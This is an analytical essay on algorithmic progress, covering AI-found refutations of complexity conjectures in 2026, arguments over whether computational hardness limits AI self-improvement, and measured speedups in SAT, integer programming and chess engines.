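The 2011 commenter gave linear programming as one example of a problem with near-optimal algorithms. The possible plans in a linear program form a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, and if a best plan exists, one can be found at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in the 1940s, moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the plan as it goes. Theorists have built artificial problems on which it takes exponentially many steps. But the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts said in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) that nobody had ever seen it run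 slowly in practice.

In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether, on a polyhedron with *n* faces in *d* dimensions, you can always get from any corner to any other along at most *n* − *d* edges. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, so the limit is three edges, which is the distance between its opposite corners. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, which has 43 dimensions according to *Non-realizability of 4091 topological prismatoids* (2026). A later counterexample with 20 dimensions exceeds Hirsch's limit by only 5%. Researchers then turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which replaces *n* − *d* with some fixed polynomial in *n* and *d*.

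The mathematician Gil Kalai led an open online collaboration on the conjecture in 2010, but it did not settle the question. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a disproof on 24 November 2026. For some families of polyhedra, the number of edges needed grows faster than any fixed power of the number of faces. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some experts had expected the conjecture to be true and others false, and that most would not have bet either way. The disproof is therefore a poor example of experts being confidently wrong.

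The disproof also established a new limit, that no simplex method that moves only between exact corners can be fast on every problem. Huiberts gives two reasons why this hardly matters in practice. The smallest polyhedron in OpenAI's construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real simplex programs already didn't move only between exact corners. They use rounded numbers and often shift the constraints slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a simplex method with shifts of this kind runs in polynomial time.

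The same release contained a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that its number of arithmetic steps depends on the number of variables and constraints but not on how many digits the input numbers have. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979 was the first to run in polynomial time, but it may take more steps when the numbers are longer. Whether any algorithm could avoid this had remained a famous open question. In 2022 Xavier Allamigeon and colleagues proved that the usual interior-point methods, the main rivals of the simplex method, cannot be strongly polynomial, so OpenAI's algorithm must work differently.

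By early December 2026, nobody had reported a solver that ran faster because of this algorithm. That is unsurprising, partly because the result was less than two weeks old. Commercial solvers also store most numbers to about 16 digits, so it matters little to their speed if the number of steps depends on the number of digits. And a polynomial running time can still be much slower than the simplex method on the problems companies solve. Kalai also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best strategy in two-player games that involve chance but no hidden information, which is closer to the kind of search AI systems do.

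### The hardness conjectures that fell in 2026

When theorists cannot prove that a problem is hard, they often show that a faster algorithm for it would also speed up some famous problem that has resisted improvement. One such problem is 3SUM, which is to decide whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and decades of work had reduced this only by powers of log *n*. Another is finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps. Many lower bounds for other problems depended on the hypotheses that these exponents could not be reduced.

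In October 2026 both hypotheses turned out to be false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm, found by Anthropic's Claude, that solves 3SUM in *n*^1.9992 steps and the network problem in *n*^2.9995. Theorists had already shown how to turn both problems into multiplying a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one, where only a small share of the entries in the product matter. Don Coppersmith's 1982 method computes every entry. Claude found a way to skip most of the work that contributes only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same approach with other algebraic formulas, without success.

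A theorem supported the 3SUM hypothesis by showing that a program needs about *n*² steps if it can examine the numbers only by testing whether a weighted sum of three of them is positive, negative or zero. Claude's algorithm uses other operations, so the theorem does not apply to it. Daniel Kane, Shachar Lovett and Shay Moran had already given theorists reason to think this restriction was severe. They showed that about *n*(log *n*)² tests are enough if each test can compare the sum of three numbers with the sum of three others.

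The Hyperclique Hypothesis was refuted despite two such theorems. In its simplest case, the problem is to search a list of three-person groups for four people such that every three of them form a group on the list. Trying all sets of four among *n* people takes about *n*⁴ steps. An algebraic algorithm has to combine four tables of numbers, one for each way of leaving out a person. Theorists had proved that an algorithm cannot beat *n*⁴ by combining all four tables in a single multiplication or by combining them in any one fixed order.

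*The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes *n*^3.99999 steps. It splits the calculation into many pieces and does each piece in whichever of two orders takes fewer steps. OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra 6 found the algorithm with very little human input, and Claude refined it. Both theorems are still true, but neither covers a program that mixes the two orders. The result also gives the first improvement on exhaustive search for a general version of 3SAT in which the goal is to satisfy as many conditions as possible.

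These refutations are not independent. Fischer notes that algebraic algorithms refuted all of the central hypotheses that fell that autumn, including the exponential time hypothesis. This suggests that theorists had one large blind spot, and that limits on other kinds of methods may be more reliable. The lower bounds that depended on these hypotheses weren't independent evidence either. Dozens of problems had looked hard for separate reasons, but one improved algorithm could make many of them easier.

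### What the new running times are worth

Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists two more old limits that AI has beaten. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes at least about *n* log *n* steps. No one found an algorithm that fast until 2019, and AI found a faster one in 2026. AI also beat the *n* log *n* running time of the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into frequencies.

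The table shows how much faster the new algorithms would be than the old ones on an input of size one million if their constant factors were no larger.

| Problem | Old running time | New running time | Speedup at *n* = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | *n*² | *n*^1.921 | about 3 times |
| Distances between all pairs of points | *n*³ | *n*^2.9994 | 0.8% |
| Multiplying *n*-digit numbers | *n* log *n* | *n*(log *n*)^0.9984 | 0.5% |
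| Fourier transform | *n* log *n* | *n*(log *n*)^0.999 | 0.3% |
| Hypercliques of four | *n*⁴ | *n*^3.99999 | 0.01% |

In practice the constant factors are probably larger, which can easily cancel gains this small. For example, a 3SUM program that runs in *n*^1.9992 time, with twice the constant factor of a quadratic program, would need more than 2^1250 numbers before it was faster.

However, first records can be a poor guide to what is possible. The first AI improvement to integer multiplication lowered the exponent of the logarithm by only 1.6 × 10^−55, but within a week of its publication the reduction had grown to 0.0016. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (2026) reached *n*^1.965 with a much simpler algorithm, and cites a computer-checked record near *n*^1.921 from 21 October, about two weeks after the first breakthrough. But some methods have a known limit, as Majdoddin's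 analysis of the 3SAT algorithms illustrates.

AI has also produced large practical gains without improving any worst-case running time. Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, gave the model planning problems from public collections that had no published optimal solution, including ten that commercial solvers had failed to solve for nine years. Many belong to NP-hard families. A single agent outperformed existing software at finding and proving optimal solutions, usually in about half an hour per problem, although a few of the answers were already in the literature. The agent tailored an algorithm to each problem and used ordinary linear programming solvers for some parts.

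The model does not always need to see the particular problem first. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave an earlier OpenAI model only a general description of problems such as managing stock or queues. The algorithms it wrote matched or beat the best existing methods on almost all test cases. Results like these are worth far more to a company planning a schedule than a slightly smaller exponent.

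### The limits that still stand

Some important conjectures were not refuted in the autumn. One concerns the orthogonal vectors problem, in which a program is given two lists of *n* strings of zeros and ones and looks for one string from each list such that the two never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about *n*² comparisons, and the conjecture is that no algorithm can do substantially better. Its main support was the strong exponential time hypothesis, which has now been refuted. But Chukhin (2026) explains in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the algorithms that refuted the hypothesis are not known to solve this problem any faster.

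Chukhin also proved, without relying on any conjecture, that circuits with a fixed number of layers of simple logic gates can't do much better than comparing every pair. This holds when the strings are somewhat longer than in the hardest version of the conjecture. A real program can do more than such a circuit, so the theorem doesn't settle how fast a program could be. The theorems about hypercliques had the same weakness.

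Theorems that cover all programs are much rarer. Until November 2026, nobody had proved that even one problem in NP requires general logic circuits whose size grows faster than in proportion to the input's. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model proved this for deciding whether all the items in a list are different, as a step in its proof about the exponent of matrix multiplication.

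These cases don't show what fraction of unproved limits are false, because limits that are beaten get far more attention than those that survive. They do show that people's long failure to beat a limit is weaker evidence for it than many theorists assumed, since several famous limits were beaten within weeks once AI systems worked on them. But none of these results weakens a correctly proved lower bound. For example, sorting 1,000 numbers using only comparisons still takes at least 8,530 of them in the worst case. Such a bound restricts AI software only if the software must solve exactly that problem, using only the operations the proof allows.

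## Do hard search problems imply diminishing returns to self-improvement?

Self-improvement could slow down even if no algorithm is near its limit. Designing a better AI is a search through possible programs and training methods, and faster computers help little with hard searches. If the only way to solve a problem with *n* yes-or-no choices is to try all 2^*n* combinations, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. If the search for better AI designs is like this, each round of self-improvement will add less than the one before.

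Eliezer Yudkowsky described this view, which he disagrees with, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), and called the outcome an "intelligence fizzle". If an AI puts *w* units of work into improving itself and gains only the logarithm of *w*, a million units of work gives a gain of about 13.8. If the AI reinvests that gain, it has 1,000,013.8 units to work with, but the logarithm rises by only about 0.00001, so the process effectively stops after one round.

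### Naam's calculation

The best-known numerical version of this argument comes from the science fiction writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first published as a blog post in early 2014. He noted that a dollar bought trillions of times more computing power than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet modelling molecules was still hard. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to *N*², where *N* is the size of the system. Naam supposed, by analogy, that the work needed to design an AI of intelligence *N* is also proportional to *N*². According to the original post, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

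The 71% figure comes from an arithmetic slip. Under the *N*² rule, doubling the designer's ability multiplies the intelligence of the design by the square root of 2, or 1.41. If the team counts as 1 and its AI as 2, the slip treats 1.41 as the intelligence of the AI's design, which makes the design 1.41/2, or 71%, as intelligent as the AI. But the team had already produced a 2, so the AI should produce 1.41 times that, or 2.83. As *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out, the AI could also match itself with almost no effort by making a copy.

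Naam's updated post has the right numbers. The new AI is about 40% more intelligent than its designer, and the next one gains 19%. Measured in doublings, the gains are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, so the total approaches one doubling. Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty of creating intelligence grows linearly or very close to linearly.

A lot depends on what counts as "very close". The table repeats the calculation for other exponents, starting each time from an AI twice as capable as its makers.

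| Work needed to design intelligence *N* | Gain in the first round | Total gain after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 100% | no limit |
| *N*^1.1 | 88% | 1,024-fold |
| *N*^1.25 | 74% | 16-fold |
| *N*² | 41% | 2-fold |
| *N*³ | 26% | 1.4-fold |

Chemistry gives no reason to prefer an exponent of 2 over 1.1. In a chemical model, *N* is the size of the input, but intelligence is not the size of any input an AI designer gives a computer. No theorem connects an AI's ability to the work needed to design it.

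The ceiling in Naam's model also comes from the assumption that every designer gets the same fixed period to work. Under the *N*² rule, a design that is twice as capable takes four times the work, so an AI that works twice as fast as its predecessor needs twice as long to design its successor. If the AIs take that extra time, their ability reaches 2, 4 and 8 after one, three and seven periods, so it grows linearly with no ceiling.

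Growth is faster still if each generation can run twice as many copies as the last. If the copies' work adds up fully, each doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. More copies normally need more chips, but an AI with a fixed stock of chips can also run more copies by making each one need fewer. The *N*² rule is therefore compatible with growth that reaches a ceiling, stays linear or is exponential, depending on how much work the AIs can do.

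In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) replied to Naam by comparing the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several poorly known quantities. Naam's exponent is also poorly known.

### Faster computers and better methods

*Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the general argument from computational complexity, then rejects it. According to this argument, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve only small cases. The best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger cases than the next best and earn only slightly larger rewards, so the long-term consequences would be small.

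The opening claim is wrong about most practical tasks, because NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case. By 2007, for example, programs had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. One planning program translated its task into a logical formula with 108 million conditions and solved it. Engineers can also change the task, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor vision can find its way.

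Protein folding was one of Naam's examples of a hard problem. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. It learned from known structures and didn't simulate the physics of folding.

The next step, from hard problems to small differences between agents, holds for faster computers that run the same method, but not for better methods. A computer that can try 2^60 combinations can handle 60 yes-or-no choices, and one a million times faster can handle about 80. But with a method that takes 1.3^*n* steps instead of 2^*n*, the original computer can handle 158. An AI that improves its own software is looking for better methods. These may also be hard to find, but complexity theory doesn't establish how hard.

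Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, used the same reasoning to reassure mathematicians. He argued that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who can make progress on them will not run out of work. The essay countered that Go is hard in the same formal sense, and programs were already far better at it than people. By the autumn of 2026, AI was also settling famous open problems in mathematics.

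The last steps of the argument do not account for how small advantages can accumulate. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had an expected score of about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that is its chance of winning each game, its chance of winning a five-game match is 99.8%. This is a good reason to think a slightly better AI could have large effects on the world. It matters less for self-improvement, because an AI that wins nearly every match can still take years to improve at all.

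### What chess ratings show

Chess also provides the best-known evidence for diminishing returns. In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy that the ratings of the best chess programs had risen almost linearly for more than 30 years. Over the same period computing power had grown exponentially, and so, according to Felten, had the performance of the algorithms.

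The difficulty of search helps to explain this. Even with perfect move ordering, looking one move further ahead in chess multiplies the work by about six. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produces only a steady increase in depth. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* notes that each increase in depth seems to add about the same number of rating points.

Felten then considered what would happen if designing AI were like chess, with intelligence growing at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. An increase in intelligence from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would only double the rate of improvement. At time *T*, intelligence would have grown to roughly *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth. Felten found it very plausible that AI design works this way, though he didn't claim to know, and he thought the burden of proof was on people who expect an intelligence explosion.

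Many of his readers objected to the way he measured skill. Chess uses Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player who is 100 points ahead should score about 64%, with a draw counting as half a win, and a player who is 400 points ahead should score about 91%. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The best programs had gained about 50 points a year, so their odds against an opponent of fixed strength had grown tenfold every eight years, which is exponential improvement.

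In his reply, CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten agreed that an exponential version of Elo, which he called "ExpElo", would give exactly the same predictions. But he considered Elo the more natural measure, because chess officials had chosen it long before this debate and the US Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced on it. A reader, Sami Liedes, argued that any numerical scale is arbitrary, because the only real facts are which players are better than which. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but thought that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

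The philosopher Toby Ord returned to the dispute in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of a player's strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds in a game between them. Ord therefore thinks it is unclear whether progress in computer chess is better described as linear or exponential.

Ord seems right about this. Chess officials chose their scale as a convenient way to classify human players, and that choice has no bearing on how useful an extra 100 points of ability would be in AI research. The choice of scale also changes Felten's conclusion. If intelligence grows as *T* log *T* on an Elo-like scale, it grows as *T*^*T* on the exponential version, which eventually overtakes every exponential. Neither curve reaches infinity in a finite time, and Ord shows that switching between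 a measure and its logarithm never changes whether a curve does. Felten's equation rules out a literal mathematical singularity, but it can't show that progress would be slow in any sense that matters to people.

Chess is also unusual in having a ceiling. A program that makes one mistake every two games, and loses whenever it does, still plays perfectly in half of its games. It should therefore score at least 25% against a perfect opponent and be rated no more than about 200 points lower. The computer scientist Ken Regan estimated that perfect play would rate around 3,600. Felten put DeepMind's AlphaZero at perhaps 3,500 and expected progress to level off within a few years. AI design may also have a ceiling, but nobody has shown that it is close.

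### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a broader case that relies less on complexity theory. He disputes the claim that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders haven't provided it.

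Thorstad's central objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. People catch the easy fish first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He adds that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

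Thorstad's closest example to AI is computer hardware. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showing that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up with Moore's law only by spending far more on research.

But falling productivity slows progress only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to make up for it. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over that period, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace rose 18-fold. Human researchers got no faster as the chips improved. If AIs running on those chips had done the research, the available research effort could have grown far more than 18-fold.

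Naam had used the same industry to argue the opposite. Intel puts tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processors to work designing better processors, yet Moore's law didn't speed up. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* suggests this is because the people didn't speed up either. Suppose researchers of constant speed take 18 months to double the speed of computers. If the researchers ran on those computers, the next doubling would take nine months and the one after that 4.5, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky didn't take this literally, since chips have physical limits and researchers have to wait for experiments and factories. His point was that faster researchers ought to produce faster progress. That seems right, although we can't tell from this how much faster.

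Thorstad also revives Felten's argument with more examples. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips has grown 33-million-fold since 1972, and few would say that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth.

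In 2025, the AI evaluator METR published a candidate measure based on how long a skilled person would need for the tasks an AI system can complete. The length of these tasks has grown exponentially. But Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that such a measure could go to infinity merely because an AI had stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, though it might still be worse than people at, for instance, learning from a few examples. METR's measure meets Thorstad's challenge, but it doesn't settle which scale is right.

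Thorstad's strongest point may be that rapid growth usually ends. A famous model from 1960 projected that world population would become infinite by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Felten had made the stronger claim in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that population had done so, with annual growth rising from 0.001% to 0.01%, 0.1% and then 1%. Population history supports both sides because growth accelerated for thousands of years and then slowed.

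The same could happen with AI. Thorstad's argument doesn't rule it out, because he allows that diminishing productivity may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. If AI made its own software 100 times more efficient before progress faded, that would be well short of what the hypothesis he attacks predicts, but still a very large change.

### Returns on reinvestment

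*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* offers a way to compare these positions. Yudkowsky asks what return an AI gets when it reinvests its improvements in further improvement. He borrows *k* from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of neutrons each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the process dies out. Growth is steady if *k* is slightly above 1, and there is an intelligence explosion if *k* is far above 1 and the rounds are short.

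Naam's *N*² rule amounts to a *k* of one-half, because each doubling of the designer's ability leads to half a doubling in the design. The philosopher David Chalmers defended a *k* of at least 1, arguing that Alan Turing was only slightly more able than an average person, yet he invented the computer while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad has two good replies. He says that this is a single case from the very start of the field, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and he doubts that the difference in design ability was small.

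Yudkowsky's evidence for a high *k* is mixed. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains apparently didn't become exponentially harder. But evolution works by random mutation and selection, and an engineer may face very different difficulties.

A more relevant example is the chess program Deep Rybka 3. By Yudkowsky's figures, its rating was about 500 points higher than that of Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and it used about a fifth of the computing power, so the gain came from better software. Yudkowsky also listed counterexamples, such as the exponential growth in scientific papers without an obvious increase in the pace of change. He concluded that no single law covers all these cases and asked people on every side to write down explicit growth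 curves so that others could test them against history.

The length of each round matters as well as the size of the return. In the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without that delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. In AI it might be seconds for a change to the tools around a model, months for a new training method and decades for a new chipmaking technology.

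Researchers can't derive a value for *k* from complexity theory. The part of the sceptics' case that survives is that later improvements are usually harder than earlier ones, and researchers have to measure how much harder. They can avoid much of the dispute over scales by measuring efficiency instead of intelligence. If an AI needs half as much computation to do the same work, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many copies of it, regardless of how we define intelligence. Researchers can then estimate how much more effort each further halving takes.

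Ord points out that such a measure leaves out gains in intelligence, so it may understate what AI could do. He also warns that measurements over a limited range can't show whether returns will stay the same beyond it. Small errors also matter when returns are near the threshold, as the difference between exponents of 1.1 and 1.25 in Naam's model shows.

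## How fast have search and other classical algorithms improved?

Better algorithms have sped up many classical computing tasks about as much as better chips have. But the gains are very uneven, and their size depends heavily on how researchers measure them. Studies of textbook algorithms count reductions in worst-case running time. Other studies run old and new programs on the same problems and often find large gains where the worst case has hardly changed.

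### Textbook algorithms

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) is the broadest study. It covers the same 113 problems as Thompson's 2022 keynote, drawn from textbooks in 11 areas of computing, with about one textbook per area for each decade since the 1960s. For each family of algorithms, meaning all those that solve the same problem, the study records every algorithm that lowered the worst-case running time.

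For comparison, they used processor speeds on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson, puts the hardware gain since 1978 at about 50,000-fold, or roughly 30% a year.

Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because a polynomial method replaced an exponential one. Overall, how algorithmic progress compares with hardware progress depends on the size of the problem.

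| Items in the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The speedup from a better algorithm can depend heavily on the size of the problem. Suppose a method that takes *n* log *n* steps replaces one that takes *n*². With 1,000 items, the number of steps falls from a million to about 10,000, a 100-fold speedup. With a billion items, it falls from a billion billion to about 30 billion, a 33-million-fold speedup. Hardware improved about 50,000-fold over four decades, which is far more than the first speedup but far less than the second.

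The yearly averages also hide how rare improvements are. The average family has had only 1.44 since its first algorithm. One problem in the study is to find the stretch of a list of numbers that has the largest sum. For a list of *n* numbers, the first method, from 1977, took about *n*³ steps, and by 1982 a newer one took about *n*. For a list of 1,000 numbers, that is a million-fold reduction in steps in five years. The growth rate has not improved since, because any program has to read the whole list.

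Progress of this kind has slowed. Researchers improved 34% of the known algorithm families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their limits, the easy discoveries had run out, or researchers had turned to approximate methods. The first explanation probably accounts for much of the slowdown, since Liu found that 64% of these problems already had optimal algorithms.

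Sherry and Thompson ignored constant factors, which would exaggerate progress if new algorithms usually did more work per step. To check, they reconstructed the full step counts of the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and the gains were nearly the same with constants included. A more serious limitation is that, like Liu, they included only exact methods and treated all exponential running times as alike. As a result, a better program for an NP-hard problem usually doesn't count as an improvement.

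### Satisfiability

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, examined measured performance in satisfiability (problems like 3SAT), game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. For the tasks she examined, gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Some of the data were too poor to separate the two clearly. For example, the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but computing power grew 10,000-fold over the same period, and Grace couldn't tell how much of the progress came from better algorithms.

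Grace's satisfiability data show how much the choice of test problems matters. On 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive solver competitions between 2007 and 2011, the best time fell by an average of 19% a year. But in a collection that a researcher had put together to illustrate fast progress, one problem took more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. Grace trusts competitions more than such collections because organisers choose the problems before they know the results.

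*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) offers the cleanest comparison of software progress with hardware progress. It tested three old solvers and three new ones on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
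| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new machine. Both combinations solved 124 problems if we count those that at least one of the three solvers could solve. So the new software improved results about as much as 20 years of hardware progress.

In the table, new hardware alone adds 27 solved problems and new software alone adds 41, but together they add 138, so about half of the total gain appears only when both change. One reason is that programmers write solvers for the machines they have. The winner of a 2019 competition solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three modern solvers on the old one.

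The modern solvers on the modern machine solved nearly every problem, so the test can't measure how much further ahead they are on harder ones. Fichte and colleagues also had to leave out recent problems that were too large for the old computer. Developers had long used this set of problems to tune their solvers, which probably helped the modern ones.

Most of the software gain came from avoiding repeated work. A traditional solver sets variables one at a time, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It may then reach the same contradiction thousands of times elsewhere in the search. A modern solver works out which of its choices caused the contradiction and adds a condition that rules out that combination everywhere. It still takes exponential time in the worst case, but many practical problems have enough structure that a few learned conditions eliminate most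 of the search.

Donald Knuth has written solvers that represent different periods, all in a uniform style, so the effect of each idea is easier to see. On the 2019 computer, his traditional solver solved 4 of the 200 problems and his solver with learned conditions solved 98. Preprocessing, which simplifies a problem before the search begins, raised the traditional solver's total from 4 to 45.

### Integer programming

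A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some of the quantities, such as the number of factories to open, must be whole numbers. This requirement makes the general problem NP-hard, but airlines, manufacturers and power companies routinely solve such programs.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer, using the fastest old solver and the fastest new one for each problem. The new software was about 9 times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs. The paper separately estimated that hardware had become about 20 times faster, so the total speedup for mixed-integer programs was about 1,000-fold.

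The 50-fold figure covers only problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. Of the 240 mixed-integer programs in a standard 2017 collection, 149 could not be solved by any of the old solvers within 24 hours on a modern machine. The new solvers typically solved these in less than two minutes.

Koch and colleagues show that combining the two results into a single speedup can give almost any answer, depending on the time limit and how unsolved problems are counted. When they stopped every run after an hour and counted unsolved problems as taking an hour, the speedup was 37-fold. With a limit of 24 hours it was 335-fold, and with a heavy penalty for unsolved problems it was 8,125-fold.

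There is good reason to be cautious about the most famous numbers in this field. Sherry and Thompson's draft quotes the mathematician Martin Grötschel's example of a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for about 43,000, but this was a single model. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that mixed-integer solvers became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, not counting hardware improvements. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that one widely used 21-year record of solver progress came from the head of a company that sells solvers, who had an incentive to show large gains. Koch and colleagues' 50-fold figure is more trustworthy, though developers had tuned the new solvers on some of the same test problems.

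Solvers got faster mainly by searching less. A solver starts by ignoring the whole-number requirement, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The solution to that program sets a limit on how good any whole-number plan can be. If that solution opens half a factory, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with the factory open and one with it closed, and repeats the process on each. It drops any case whose limit is worse than the best plan found so far.

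The number of cases can still double with every yes-or-no choice, and no improvement since 2001 has changed that. But modern solvers add constraints that rule out fractional plans without ruling out any whole-number ones, which tightens the limits. Heuristics find a good plan early, which lets the solver drop more cases, and preprocessing removes variables that don't matter. On one test problem, the old solver examined 687,056 cases and the new one examined 915. The time fell from 411 seconds on an old computer to 0.03 seconds on a new one, and faster hardware accounts for only about a factor of 20.

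Ordinary linear programming shows the same gap between guarantees and performance. Koch and colleagues found that theoretical progress there had been "quite limited" over the 20 years in which solvers became nine times faster. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that the ellipsoid method, though guaranteed to run in polynomial time, never performed well enough to be useful. Researchers replaced it with a version of the simplex method, which has no such guarantee but produced "astonishing" results.

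In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that developers now use them effectively for linear programs. It estimates that mixed-integer programming has become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, including gains from hardware.

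### Chess engines

Chess is the best test of whether programs can keep improving once their search algorithm is near-optimal. Pearl proved in 1982 that alpha-beta pruning has the best possible rate of growth for certain game trees. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish, the highest-rated of the engines it lists, still largely relies on the same core algorithm as the classical programs. Yet *PAWN* (2026) gives estimated ratings of 2,747 for the first version of Stockfish and 3,692 for Stockfish 18. With that gap, the first version should win none of 100 games against Stockfish 18.

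A large part of the improvement came from better judgement of positions. Early versions of Stockfish scored positions with hand-written rules, so the programmers' understanding of chess limited the engine. In September 2020, Stockfish 12 began using a small neural network. A move changes only a few squares, so the engine can update most of the network's calculation instead of repeating it, and the network is fast enough to use inside an alpha-beta search. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) puts the gain at roughly 130 rating points, enough to score about 68% against the previous version. The new engine still ran on ordinary laptops.

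Several people have tried to separate the contributions of software and hardware to progress in computer chess. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports an experiment that limited the chess engine Stockfish 8 to the number of positions an older computer could have examined. At the speed of a 1994 desktop computer, it still played at Garry Kasparov's level. IBM's Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. However, the experiment didn't run on a real 1994 machine, and it gave the engine more memory than one would have had.

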